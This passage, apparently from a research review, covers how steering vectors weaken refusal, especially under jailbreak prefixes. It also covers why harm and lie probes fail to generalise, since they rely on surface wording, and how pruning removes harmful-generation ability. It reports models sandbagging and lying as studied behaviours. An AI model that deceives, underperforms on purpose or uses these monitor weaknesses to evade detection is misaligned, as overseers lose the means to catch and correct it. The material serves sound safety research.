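$$E=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ without steering and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the steered area. Squaring the changes means that an improvement counts as much as a decline, so a high $E$ shows that a vector is imprecise, but not that it is harmful.

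Scores for social behaviours fell most, by as much as 76%. Steering against refusal lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. On average, though, social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models, while reasoning changed by less than 2%.

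The experiments on refusal removed it instead of adding it, because adding it makes models refuse everything. The results therefore show what else changes when a safeguard breaks, but provide little evidence about the side effects of installing one. The harms also didn't all change together. Without refusal, Llama agreed with toxic statements about minorities far more often, but Qwen's answers to them hardly changed.

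Steering against bias is closer to what a developer would do. Siu and colleagues found that steering Qwen against implicit bias (stereotyped guesses about people) could worsen explicit bias (agreement with toxic statements). The gains were small, since no method closed more than 20% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Steering Llama to stop contradicting the text it was given had more serious side effects. It made the model partly willing to answer harmful requests, more explicitly biased and worse at moral questions.

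Both cases occurred with conditional steering, although it usually helped. On refusal, it had about the same effect as steering chosen purely for strength, with much smaller side effects. It did poorly on bias because the bias questions were too similar to the harmless prompts used to set the trigger, so the trigger fired when it shouldn't have. Side effects also often more than doubled when the researchers chose the layer and strength without a rule that rejected settings with a large effect on ordinary prompts.

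Siu and colleagues suggest that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so that steering one concept also shifts others whose directions overlap with it. Their experiments don't test this explanation. No single method was best everywhere, and the same intervention had different side effects in different models, so a developer can't use the side effects measured in Llama to predict those in Qwen.

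### Refusal as the common path

Many of these side effects may have the same cause. Adding a vector for an unrelated trait will make the model refuse harmful requests of every kind more often if the vector points partly along the refusal direction, and less often if it points partly the opposite way.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests this by steering six models with vectors for traits such as self-awareness, flattery and openness. The researchers measured how often the models answered harmful requests that were paired with a simple attack. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack's success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relationship.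 In Qwen 7B, each 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a drop in the success rate of about 12.5 percentage points per unit of steering strength.

Raj's finding that similarity barely predicts side effects seems to conflict with this result, possibly because the two studies made different comparisons. Raj compared arbitrary pairs of behaviours across many layers, while this study compared every vector with one direction chosen for its power over refusal, in layers where steering worked well. Judging by the p-values, each regression in this study also seems to rest on only about nine vectors. The safest reading is that similarity to the refusal direction helps predict effects on refusal, and that similarity between two other directions is a much weaker predictor of side effects.

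Adding one of the vectors, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, made the models safer under attack because it pointed partly along the refusal direction, but it also made them refuse many more harmless requests. A developer who wanted to reduce hostility towards LGBTQ people would subtract that vector. Because of this overlap, subtracting it should also weaken refusal of other harmful requests, such as requests for weapons. Reducing one harm could therefore make another worse, even if the directions for hostility and weapons were unrelated.

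Removing the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction reduced the side effect by only about 15% to 25% on average in the five larger models. Refusal may also depend on other directions, or later layers may restore the removed part.

### The part of a vector that weakens safety

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, replace the standard refusal direction with one learned for each steering vector. They remove the learned direction from the vector and stretch what is left back to the original length. The search adjusts the direction to make the steered model refuse more harmful requests, subject to two limits: the vector must keep nearly its original effect, and it must not cause more refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded, across three steered traits and seven test conditions,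 most of them attacks:

| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

On average, the corrected vectors kept between 88% and 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model. Most of the damage to safety therefore came from a part of the vector that the intended effect didn't need. The two Qwen models became safer than they were without steering, because the search rewards extra refusal even beyond the original level. Both limits were necessary. In a test on Llama without them, refusals of borderline harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points.

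The learned directions also help show whether one general correction could work for every vector. Directions for different traits were related but far from identical, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a flattery vector they hadn't used to compute it. The original flattery vector raised the attacks' success rate by 10.6 percentage points over the unsteered model. Removing the average direction reduced that rise to 4.7 points, while removing a direction learned for the flattery vector itself brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

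The geometric model gives a similar result. In it, the mean of three directions with a pairwise similarity of 0.5 has a similarity of 0.61 to a fourth. A general correction is a reasonable first step for a new vector, but a specific one works much better. Each search for a specific correction took about 90 minutes on one high-end graphics processor for the smaller models. At that rate, a developer with twelve category vectors would need about 18 hours of computing, and would have to repeat the work for every new model.

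### Side effects that appear only under attack

Ordinary tests can miss these problems. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides the specificity of a steering method into three requirements: the model should keep its general abilities, keep behaviours closely related to the target, and keep those related behaviours when inputs are unusual or adversarial.

Researchers used five methods to steer four models to refuse fewer harmless requests, then checked whether the models still refused harmful ones. The models mostly still refused harmful requests that were plainly worded. On these, Llama-3.1-8B had a safety score of 0.97 out of 1 before steering, and steering changed it by between −0.10 and +0.01. When the requests came with a prefix designed to get round safety training, the unsteered score was 0.55, and every method lowered it further, by 0.19 to 0.30. The other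 three models also became more vulnerable to requests with the prefix, though by smaller amounts.

In Qwen, the activations for disguised harmful requests were much closer to those for harmless requests than the activations for plain harmful requests were. This may be why a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. One of the five methods makes its vector perpendicular to the direction for justified refusal, but it still lowered Llama's score under attack by 0.25. Goyal and Daumé found the same weakness when they steered models to rely on supplied documents instead of memory. The models stayed as accurate on questions without a document, but irrelevant documents misled them more easily.

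An intervention that reduces refusal is likely to weaken refusal of harmful requests, so these figures don't carry over to a vector that targets hate speech, though the testing method does. A developer checking that a hate-speech vector doesn't affect responses to weapons requests should include disguised requests, because plain ones may show no change.

### Do the image conflicts carry over to language models?

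The most important difference is that chat models with safety training can refuse requests, while the image generators in these experiments cannot. Guidance can only change what the picture shows, and removing hateful content does not require removing nudity. In chat models, Joad and colleagues found that refusal directions for different harms have much the same effect. If a vector for one harm acts mainly through refusal, it should therefore reduce other harms too, but also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

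Vectors that change the content of an answer without causing a refusal are closer to image guidance, and conflicts are more likely with them. SafeSteer's vector for sexual content is a possible example, because it may have made Llama-3.1 less safe by weakening its existing refusals. The studio with the crime game faces this risk with a hate-speech vector that keeps its characters in role, because steering them away from refusal could also make them more willing to explain how to build a weapon. A language model without safety training has few refusals to weaken, so its harms might interact more like those in an image generator.

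In image guidance, the text encoder determines how much weight each harmful keyword gets, whereas a developer who averages steering vectors sets the weights directly and can give sexual content the same weight as violence. This avoids the problem of a badly balanced word list leaving one harm with too little weight, but the directions can still cancel each other. The SorryBench refusal directions in Gemma are so similar that little would cancel. Harmfulness directions vary more between categories, so averaging them carries a greater risk of cancellation.

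Timing may matter less in language models, though nobody has shown this for harm categories. An image generator works on the whole picture at every step, and the relations between its harm directions shift as the picture forms. A language model usually receives the same vector at every token. But a conversation can drift from one harm to another, which would leave a category chosen from the opening message out of date. The image experiment had a similar problem when language models chose the category only once.

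Answering this directly for language models would require a table like the one for images, with each harm's vector tested on every other harm, but the language-model experiments discussed here don't include one. A full table for the twelve MLCommons categories would cover 144 combinations of vector and category, or 288 if the developer also tests disguised requests. A single general vector would need only 12 tests, or 24 with disguised requests, so its side effects are far easier to check.

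## Do detectors trained on some harms catch others?

A detector doesn't change a model's behaviour until it flags something, so adding a hate-speech detector can't make the model's answers about weapons more dangerous. The main question is whether a detector trained on some harms also catches others, because a developer may then need only one. Detectors often do much worse on new datasets, because they have learned the wording of harmful prompts more than the harm. Many published accuracy figures come from tests on the same datasets that supplied the training prompts, so they can overstate how well a detector will catch other harms.

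### Three tests that measure different things

Suppose a developer trains a probe on requests about malware and fraud. They can test it on other prompts from the same dataset, on malware and fraud requests from another dataset, or on requests about self-harm, which the training data didn't cover. Researchers may call a good result on any of these tests generalisation, but only the self-harm test measures transfer between harms.

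Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Roughly half the prompts were harmless. The others included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (requests disguised to get round safety training), instructions hidden in emails or other material an AI agent reads, and attempts to extract secrets such as passwords. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912. Also leaving out the other datasets of the same kind lowered it to about 0.88.

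The average hides a large difference between kinds of prompt. The table shows the probe's accuracy on datasets missing from its training data:

| Prompts tested | Similar datasets in training | No similar datasets in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Training on other datasets of the same kind hardly helped the probe detect jailbreaks and hidden instructions. On one collection of hidden instructions, it scored 9.9 points higher when its training data excluded the other two. But on harmful requests, its score fell 26.5 points without the similar dataset. Fomin's explanation is that prompts from the two datasets in that group, AdvBench and HarmBench, produce similar activations.

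The result shows that a probe trained on jailbreaks and hidden instructions misses more than half of plainly worded harmful requests. But these groups are forms of attack, not kinds of harm. "Harmful requests" covers malware, weapons and every other kind of harm, so the result doesn't show whether a probe trained on malware would catch requests about self-harm.

Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, has the opposite gap. It caught 97.4% of the harmful requests but only 28.9% of the jailbreaks and 27.4% of the hidden instructions, and it wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. At a similar false-alarm rate of 3.7%, Fomin's probe caught 64.7% of the harmful requests, 59.5% of the jailbreaks and 53.1% of the hidden instructions. A detector can therefore cover many categories of harm but work well on only one form of request.

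### Learning the dataset instead of the harm

Six of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe can label their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset, without detecting malicious content. The datasets are also easy to recognise, since a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its activations 89% of the time.

To look for such shortcuts, Fomin trained the probe on sparse autoencoder features and checked how much weight each feature kept when one dataset was missing. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all the data and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

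$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means that no single dataset accounts for the feature's usefulness. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. But zeroing those 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, which suggests that some of those directions also carry information about harm.

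Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated the shortcuts in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but their accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two unfamiliar harmful datasets. It fell by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, an unfamiliar set of harmless instructions, because the probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless.

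Their accuracy figures also show how often each probe raised an alarm. These are the rates for probes trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca:

| Model | Dolly (harmless) flagged | HarmBench (harmful) flagged | AdvBench (harmful) flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
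| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

In three of the seven models, the probe flagged harmless Dolly instructions more often than harmful HarmBench requests. Using a larger model, a different layer, or a different type of classifier didn't reliably help.

Wang and colleagues then separated phrasing from content. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones and keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o reworded the same sentences to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also raised false alarms because of individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which use alarming words in innocent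 ways, such as asking how to kill a computer process. In the crime game, a probe like this would raise frequent false alarms, because the characters often talk about killing.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets, nearly as high as the probes. Maruyama and Pace had seen a related problem in Olmo, where wording alone let a network with random weights separate harmful from harmless prompts.

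When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models themselves answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. A probe won't necessarily learn to detect a model's general concept of harm when the training data contains an easier cue, so the probes' failures don't show that models lack that concept.

### Why other studies find better transfer

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports much better results on new datasets. Its author computed a harm direction in each of 12 small models from 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The mean AUROC for separating harmful requests in HarmBench and JailbreakBench from Alpaca instructions was about 0.96, and it was higher for separating them from XSTest's harmless questions that sound alarming.

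The author removed final punctuation from all the prompts before computing the directions, which probably helped. Every AdvBench prompt had ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt had, so checking the last character alone distinguished the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. The datasets were also more alike than those of Wang and colleagues, who trained on questions and tested mainly on direct instructions.

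The two studies also used different measures. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks prompts, while accuracy also depends on its threshold. Suppose a probe gives a prompt 1.2 points for phrasing typical of its harmful training data and 0.8 points for harmful content, and flags anything above 1. In training, harmful prompts score 2 and harmless ones score 0. In a new dataset without the typical phrasing, harmful prompts score 0.8 and harmless ones score 0. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but the probe misses every harmful prompt. It would also flag a harmless prompt with the typical phrasing, which would score 1.2. A shift like this could explain part of the disagreement between the studies, but not the cases where probes flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

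A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most harmful prompts when it is set to raise few false alarms. A company that screens millions of messages can tolerate few false alarms, so the share of harm a detector catches at a low false-alarm rate matters more than its AUROC. In the *Harmful Intent* study, a direction optimised for ranking had an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A plain difference of means had an AUROC of 0.975 and caught 71% at the same rate. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30%.

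Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested transfer between datasets more broadly. They used seven safety benchmarks and nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, left out one benchmark at a time, and trained on the other six. Their method, Geometry-Lite, measures at each layer whether a prompt is on the safe or unsafe side according to the mean activations, the nearest training examples and a trained linear boundary. It then summarises the results in 39 numbers. They also tested simpler detectors, including one that projects each layer's activation onto the difference of means:

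| Detector | AUROC, all benchmarks in training | Mean AUROC, benchmark left out | ToxicChat left out | DoNotAnswer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-layer probe | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.751 | 0.880 |
| Trained boundaries, all layers | 0.954 | 0.889 | 0.799 | 0.933 |
| Differences of means, all layers | 0.911 | 0.889 | 0.877 | 0.868 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.798 | 0.974 |

The differences of means scored lowest when the training data included every benchmark, but their scores fell the least when one was left out. They did best by a wide margin on ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages, and worst on DoNotAnswer. On three benchmarks that Sim and Park had singled out in advance as hard, the trained boundary separated safe from unsafe prompts by 2.80 standardised units in the training data but only 0.85 in the benchmark left out. For the difference of means, the separation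 fell from 1.06 to 0.95.

A trained probe gives weight to any cue that separates the training prompts, including accidental ones. A difference of means can't single out the most useful cues, which probably makes it less accurate on familiar data but also less fragile. A developer who wants a general detector therefore has a reason to include the generic direction, even if a trained probe scores higher in ordinary tests.

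Still, the seven benchmarks cover overlapping harms, so they test transfer to new datasets rather than to new harms. On the three hard benchmarks, the best version of the detector caught only 37.5% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Detecting harm or predicting refusal

A probe can also look general because it detects when the model is about to refuse. Such a probe will catch every kind of harmful request that the model already refuses and miss the kinds the model would answer, so it adds little protection, however many categories it covers.

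Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested for this in 15 models. They compared pairs of models on the prompts that exactly one of the two refused. If $\pi_{AB}$ is the AUROC with which model A's detector separates the prompts A refused from those it answered, their statistic is

$$\Pi_{AB}=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1$$

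The statistic is exactly 0 if both detectors give each prompt the same score regardless of which model they read, and positive if each detector follows its own model's decision. A direct estimate of each model's probability of refusing scored 0.45 to 0.49 on this statistic.

Detectors applied at the end of the user's instruction, where Zhao and colleagues had found the harmfulness direction, were largely independent of the model's decision, but they were no better than detectors that didn't use the model's internals. Mishra and colleagues reworded harmful and harmless requests, added persuasive framing and disguised some of them. Probes did about as well on these prompts as classifiers trained on a standard numerical summary of the text. The detector Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal, ranked prompts less accurately in every model than a classifier that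 counts words and gives rare ones more weight.

Detectors did better just before the reply, catching 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But they tracked the model's decision to refuse, and part of their advantage came from refusals that the automatic scoring had missed.

SafeSwitch, a method from Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, shows how this can affect particular categories. It uses one probe to estimate whether a request is harmful and another to estimate whether the model will comply, and multiplies the results:

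$$p_{\text{unsafe}}=p_{\text{harmful request}}\times p_{\text{compliance}}$$

When the product exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch changes the model's final layer so that the model refuses and explains why. In Llama-3.1-8B, the combined probe reached an F1 score above 90% after the model had generated three tokens.

Across the 45 categories in Han and colleagues' version of SORRY-Bench, the probe was least accurate on environmental crimes, financial advice and the promotion of religion. It generally did worse in categories where the model complied more often. The researchers suggest that these topics may be rare in the model's original training data. Another possibility is that the model doesn't represent these requests as harmful, so its activations contain less for the probe to detect. Either way, the categories where the model refuses least are the ones that most need a separate detector, because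 a general detector tends to be weakest there too.

Broader training data did help the part of SafeSwitch that produces refusals. Without that part, Llama complied with 58.1% of SORRY-Bench requests. Training it on a different benchmark, TrustLLM, cut this to 29.6%, while training it on SORRY-Bench cut it to 13.3%. On TrustLLM, Llama complied with 8.9% of requests after training on SORRY-Bench and 9.9% after training on TrustLLM itself. Han and colleagues think SORRY-Bench worked slightly better there because it covers a wider range of harms. Training on both gave the lowest compliance rates on both benchmarks.

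### Lie detectors, the best-studied case

Researchers have compared general and specific detectors most thoroughly for deception, sorting lies into types and testing whether a detector for one type catches another.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples of lies and truthful answers from open models in 12 settings. The lies included contradicting a known fact under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistake, pretending to lack an ability (sandbagging) and giving a false account of how the model reached an answer. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

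Training detectors on more datasets didn't make them better at catching new types of lie. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and longer training didn't close the gap between familiar and new types either. When detectors did catch a new type, it superficially resembled the lies they were trained on. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures with text characters also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve pretending to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't catch lies told while playing a role.

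The labels may be part of the problem. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check them, about a quarter changed. A model that plays a company's spokesperson may not be lying in the same sense as one that contradicts its own earlier answer. The model may also be unable to identify why it gave an answer, in which case training on its own reports would not reveal the lie. Size made a large difference. The best general detector in this case was a larger, more capable model, Qwen3-235B, rather than one with more varied training. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked, with no training on any type of lie.

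Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, compared one probe with many more directly. They trained each probe on the same factual statements, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. By changing these instructions, they made probes for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. They tested them on ten datasets of answers from Gemma 2 9B:

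| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain over the standard probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The larger gain overstates what a developer could achieve, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. Even if all 16 probes were equally good, the highest score would usually be above average by luck. To check how much luck mattered, they picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so a large part of the advantage is real.

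They also wrote a new test set for each type of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should match. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the best three in only eight. If the 16 probes had ranked at random, the matching one would have placed that high in about three cases. A probe built for one type of deception therefore tends to work well on that type, but several others may work equally well.

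The 16 probes also fell into four groups, with similar scores within each group. One group contained six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.85. Four detectors might therefore catch most of what all 16 catch. The gains varied by dataset. On a dataset of lies told under social pressure, the best probe raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, while on one where the prompts openly told the model to lie, the standard probe already reached 0.984.

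Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an organisation should decide which kinds of deception it is worried about and use probes suited to them. This works when the threat is known. An organisation worried about several kinds could run several probes at once, but their false alarms would add up.

### A general signal inside a specific probe

Types of deception may have something in common even when a detector transfers poorly between them. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 for models that denied insider trading when questioned, 0.706 for models that concealed it in a report, and 0.606 for sandbagging.

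They then broke the activations into their 100 main directions of variation, or principal components, and looked for a small set that would help the probe work on a new dataset. They added one component at a time, each time retraining the probe on the role-play data and keeping the component that most improved results on the new dataset. With 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 for the insider-trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging, close to the results of probes trained directly on those datasets. The role-play data therefore contained a signal that carried over, but ordinary training gave too much weight to other components.

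This search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer wouldn't have if nobody had foreseen it, so Yoo and Skapars tried choosing components without them. They had a language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, describe the difference, and rate how well it would probably carry over to other kinds of deception. The 19 top-rated components gave an AUROC of 0.881 for the insider-trading reports, which closed 78% of the gap to the full search, and 0.662 for sandbagging, which closed 25%.

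The components that the original probe relied on most were of little use for this, because they reflected surface features of the role-play scenarios. Choosing components by how well they separated the new dataset's own classes also failed on sandbagging, doing worse than guessing. These experiments cover only one model and one training dataset, but they weaken the case for a separate probe for every type of deception. A probe trained on one type may fail on others because it has also learned features particular to its training data, so removing some of its inputs can make it more general.

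### From lies to harmful content

These deception results don't apply directly to harmful requests. Whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, which readers can't see in the text. Most harmful requests are recognisable from the text, and people agree more readily on how to label them. Chat models also learn to refuse many kinds of harm in similar ways, so detectors for different harms can use a shared signal that may not exist for lying. The deception results therefore probably understate how well detectors transfer to harms that models usually refuse. The shared signal is weak for harms that models tend to answer, so a detector may do no better on those than the lie detectors did on new types of lie.

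The way lie detectors fail is more likely to carry over to harm detectors. Hopkins and colleagues warn that a harm detector trained on one kind of data may fail on new types of harm, and the experiments with reworded prompts show that harm probes also rely on surface cues. If surface resemblance matters more than the category of harm, a fraud detector might catch a phishing request written as an email but miss the same fraud in a conversation.

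A proper test would leave out one harm category at a time. Fomin's test comes closest among these detector studies, but it leaves out all plain harmful requests together. A developer could keep the categories apart as Orgad and colleagues did in their pruning experiments. They removed overlapping prompts from both the training and test data, took the two sets from different datasets, and required at least 50 training prompts.

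For a detector, a change of dataset can lower the score by itself, so the developer also needs a comparison. For a category $Y$ and a new dataset $D_Y$ that contains it, the cost of leaving $Y$ out is

$$\text{cost}(Y)=\text{AUROC}_{\text{trained with }Y}(D_Y)-\text{AUROC}_{\text{trained without }Y}(D_Y)$$

Both detectors are tested on the same unfamiliar wording, so the difference in their performance reflects the category missing from one detector's training data, provided that both had the same amount of training data. Covering the twelve MLCommons categories takes up to 24 detectors. Difference-of-means detectors need little data or compute. In the *Harmful Intent* study, they stopped improving at about 50 examples per class and took less than a millisecond to compute.

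The earlier geometric model suggests that leaving a category out of training should reduce its detection only slightly for hate speech and crime, whose refusal directions nearly coincide in Gemma, and more for privacy, whose harmfulness direction was furthest from the rest in Olmo. A category with a small drop probably doesn't need its own detector, but one with a large drop needs its own examples in the training data or a classifier that can work from a written policy instead.

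## Can the ability to produce harm be removed once for all categories?

If a detector misses a harmful request, the model can still answer it. Removing the ability to produce harm changes the model itself, so it can't give a useful answer even when every detector misses the request. To produce a harmful answer, a model needs both dangerous knowledge and the ability to write the answer. Pruning can weaken that ability across many categories at once, while work on removing dangerous knowledge usually treats one hazard at a time. Fine-tuning can often undo both kinds of removal. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has lasted longer than removing the knowledge after training.

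### Scoring every weight twice

Orgad and colleagues, whose pruning of malware examples also reduced hate speech, start from a set $D$ of harmful requests and the model's own harmful answers to them. The loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer, so it rises as the answer becomes less likely. Each weight $W_{ij}$ gets the score

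$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

Zeroing the weight changes the loss by about $-I(W_{ij})$. Suppose a weight equals 2, and the loss falls by 0.3 per unit as the weight grows. Its score is 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, so zeroing it should raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers look for the most negative scores and leave weights with positive scores alone, because those weights make harmful answers less likely. The estimate uses only the slope of the loss, so the researchers don't have to zero billions of weights one by one.

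They then score every weight again on harmless Alpaca instructions. This time they ignore the sign, since a weight that matters in either direction is worth keeping. If $S_{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the top fraction $q$ of weights for harmful answers and $S_{\text{harmless}}(p)$ is the top fraction $p$ for harmless ones, they zero the difference between the two sets:

$$S(p,q)=S_{\text{harm}}(q)\setminus S_{\text{harmless}}(p)$$

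For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $q$ was 0.004% and $p$ was 0.07%, so the protected list was much longer than the harmful one. The share of weights zeroed, roughly 0.0005% to 0.001%, would be 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

These weights are necessary for much of the harmful output but not sufficient for it. A model that kept only these weights would produce nothing useful.

### From one category to the others

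To test transfer, the researchers pruned weights chosen using one category of harm, then measured harmful answers in another. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In almost every pair tested, pruning for the first category substantially reduced harmful answers in the second. Some combinations are missing because, as Orgad (2026) explained in a talk about the work, some categories had too few prompts left after the team removed those that also belonged to the other category.

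The weight sets themselves also overlap. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two random sets that each held 0.001% of a model's weights would have an overlap index of about 0.000005, so even a modest overlap would be far above chance. The sets for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially in many layers. The overlap between the set for a harm category and the set for ordinary trivia questions was close to zero.

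Trivia is a weak control, however, because its answers are short, while a harmful answer is often a long list of steps. Some of the shared weights might therefore produce the format rather than the harmful content. Protecting the weights that matter for Alpaca should remove part of this effect, because Alpaca also contains requests for instructions and lists. A set of harmless how-to guides would be a better control.

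If the studio with the crime game pruned its model using hate speech, the characters would probably lose much of their ability to talk about crimes too. Pruning is attractive for an all-purpose chatbot because removing one kind of harmful output also reduces others, but this effect rules it out for a product that has to treat harms differently.

### How much harm is left

Orgad and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a classifier that considers both whether the model complied and how useful its answer was. With refusal bypassed, pruning cut Llama's score on AdvBench requests from 0.55 to 0.04 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 0.17 to 0. The pruning examples also came from AdvBench.

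Pruning worked less well on a harder test, which used requests from a different dataset and bypassed refusal more thoroughly. Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. In five further tests that bypassed refusal in other ways, the reduction ranged from 32% to more than 99%. Pruning therefore weakens the ability to produce harm across categories, but it doesn't reliably eliminate it.

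The scores also combine two effects, since some pruned models wrote weak or evasive answers and others wrote gibberish. According to Orgad, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost all coherence on harmful requests while the larger one stayed more coherent, which partly explains why the larger one scored higher. Both still wrote normally about other subjects.

Three controls support the claim that these particular weights matter. Zeroing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmful answers or general ability. Zeroing the next-ranked weights reduced harm, but by less, and the gap was wider in the Qwen models. The third control used the same method to prune for factual knowledge, with 1,000 trivia questions in place of harmful requests. As the models lost facts, they lost the ability to write harmful answers at about the same rate. So the method can't isolate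 every ability, and factual knowledge seems to be much more entangled with a model's other abilities than harmful generation is.

Refusal was easier to localize than the ability to produce harm. Pruning refusal weights in a narrow band of layers, 11% to 16% of the model, weakened refusal as much as pruning them throughout. No band that narrow was enough to match the full effect on harmful production. That took half the layers in Llama, and even half fell short in the Qwen models. The ability to produce harm is shared across harms but spread through the network, which may be a reason to be cautious about any safeguard that acts at one layer.

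### What safety training contributes

The separation between harmful and harmless production isn't present from the start. Orgad and colleagues pruned successive versions of Olmo 3 7B at many different strengths. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that they achieved without losing more than 10 percentage points of trivia accuracy:

| Olmo 3 7B after | Refusal bypassed | Refusal bypassed more thoroughly |
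|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | – |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and preference optimisation trains it to favour better answers over worse ones. After supervised fine-tuning, most of the apparent gain from pruning came from extra refusals, which the researchers found when they bypassed refusal more thoroughly. They could prune the ability to produce harm itself without much damage only after preference optimisation.

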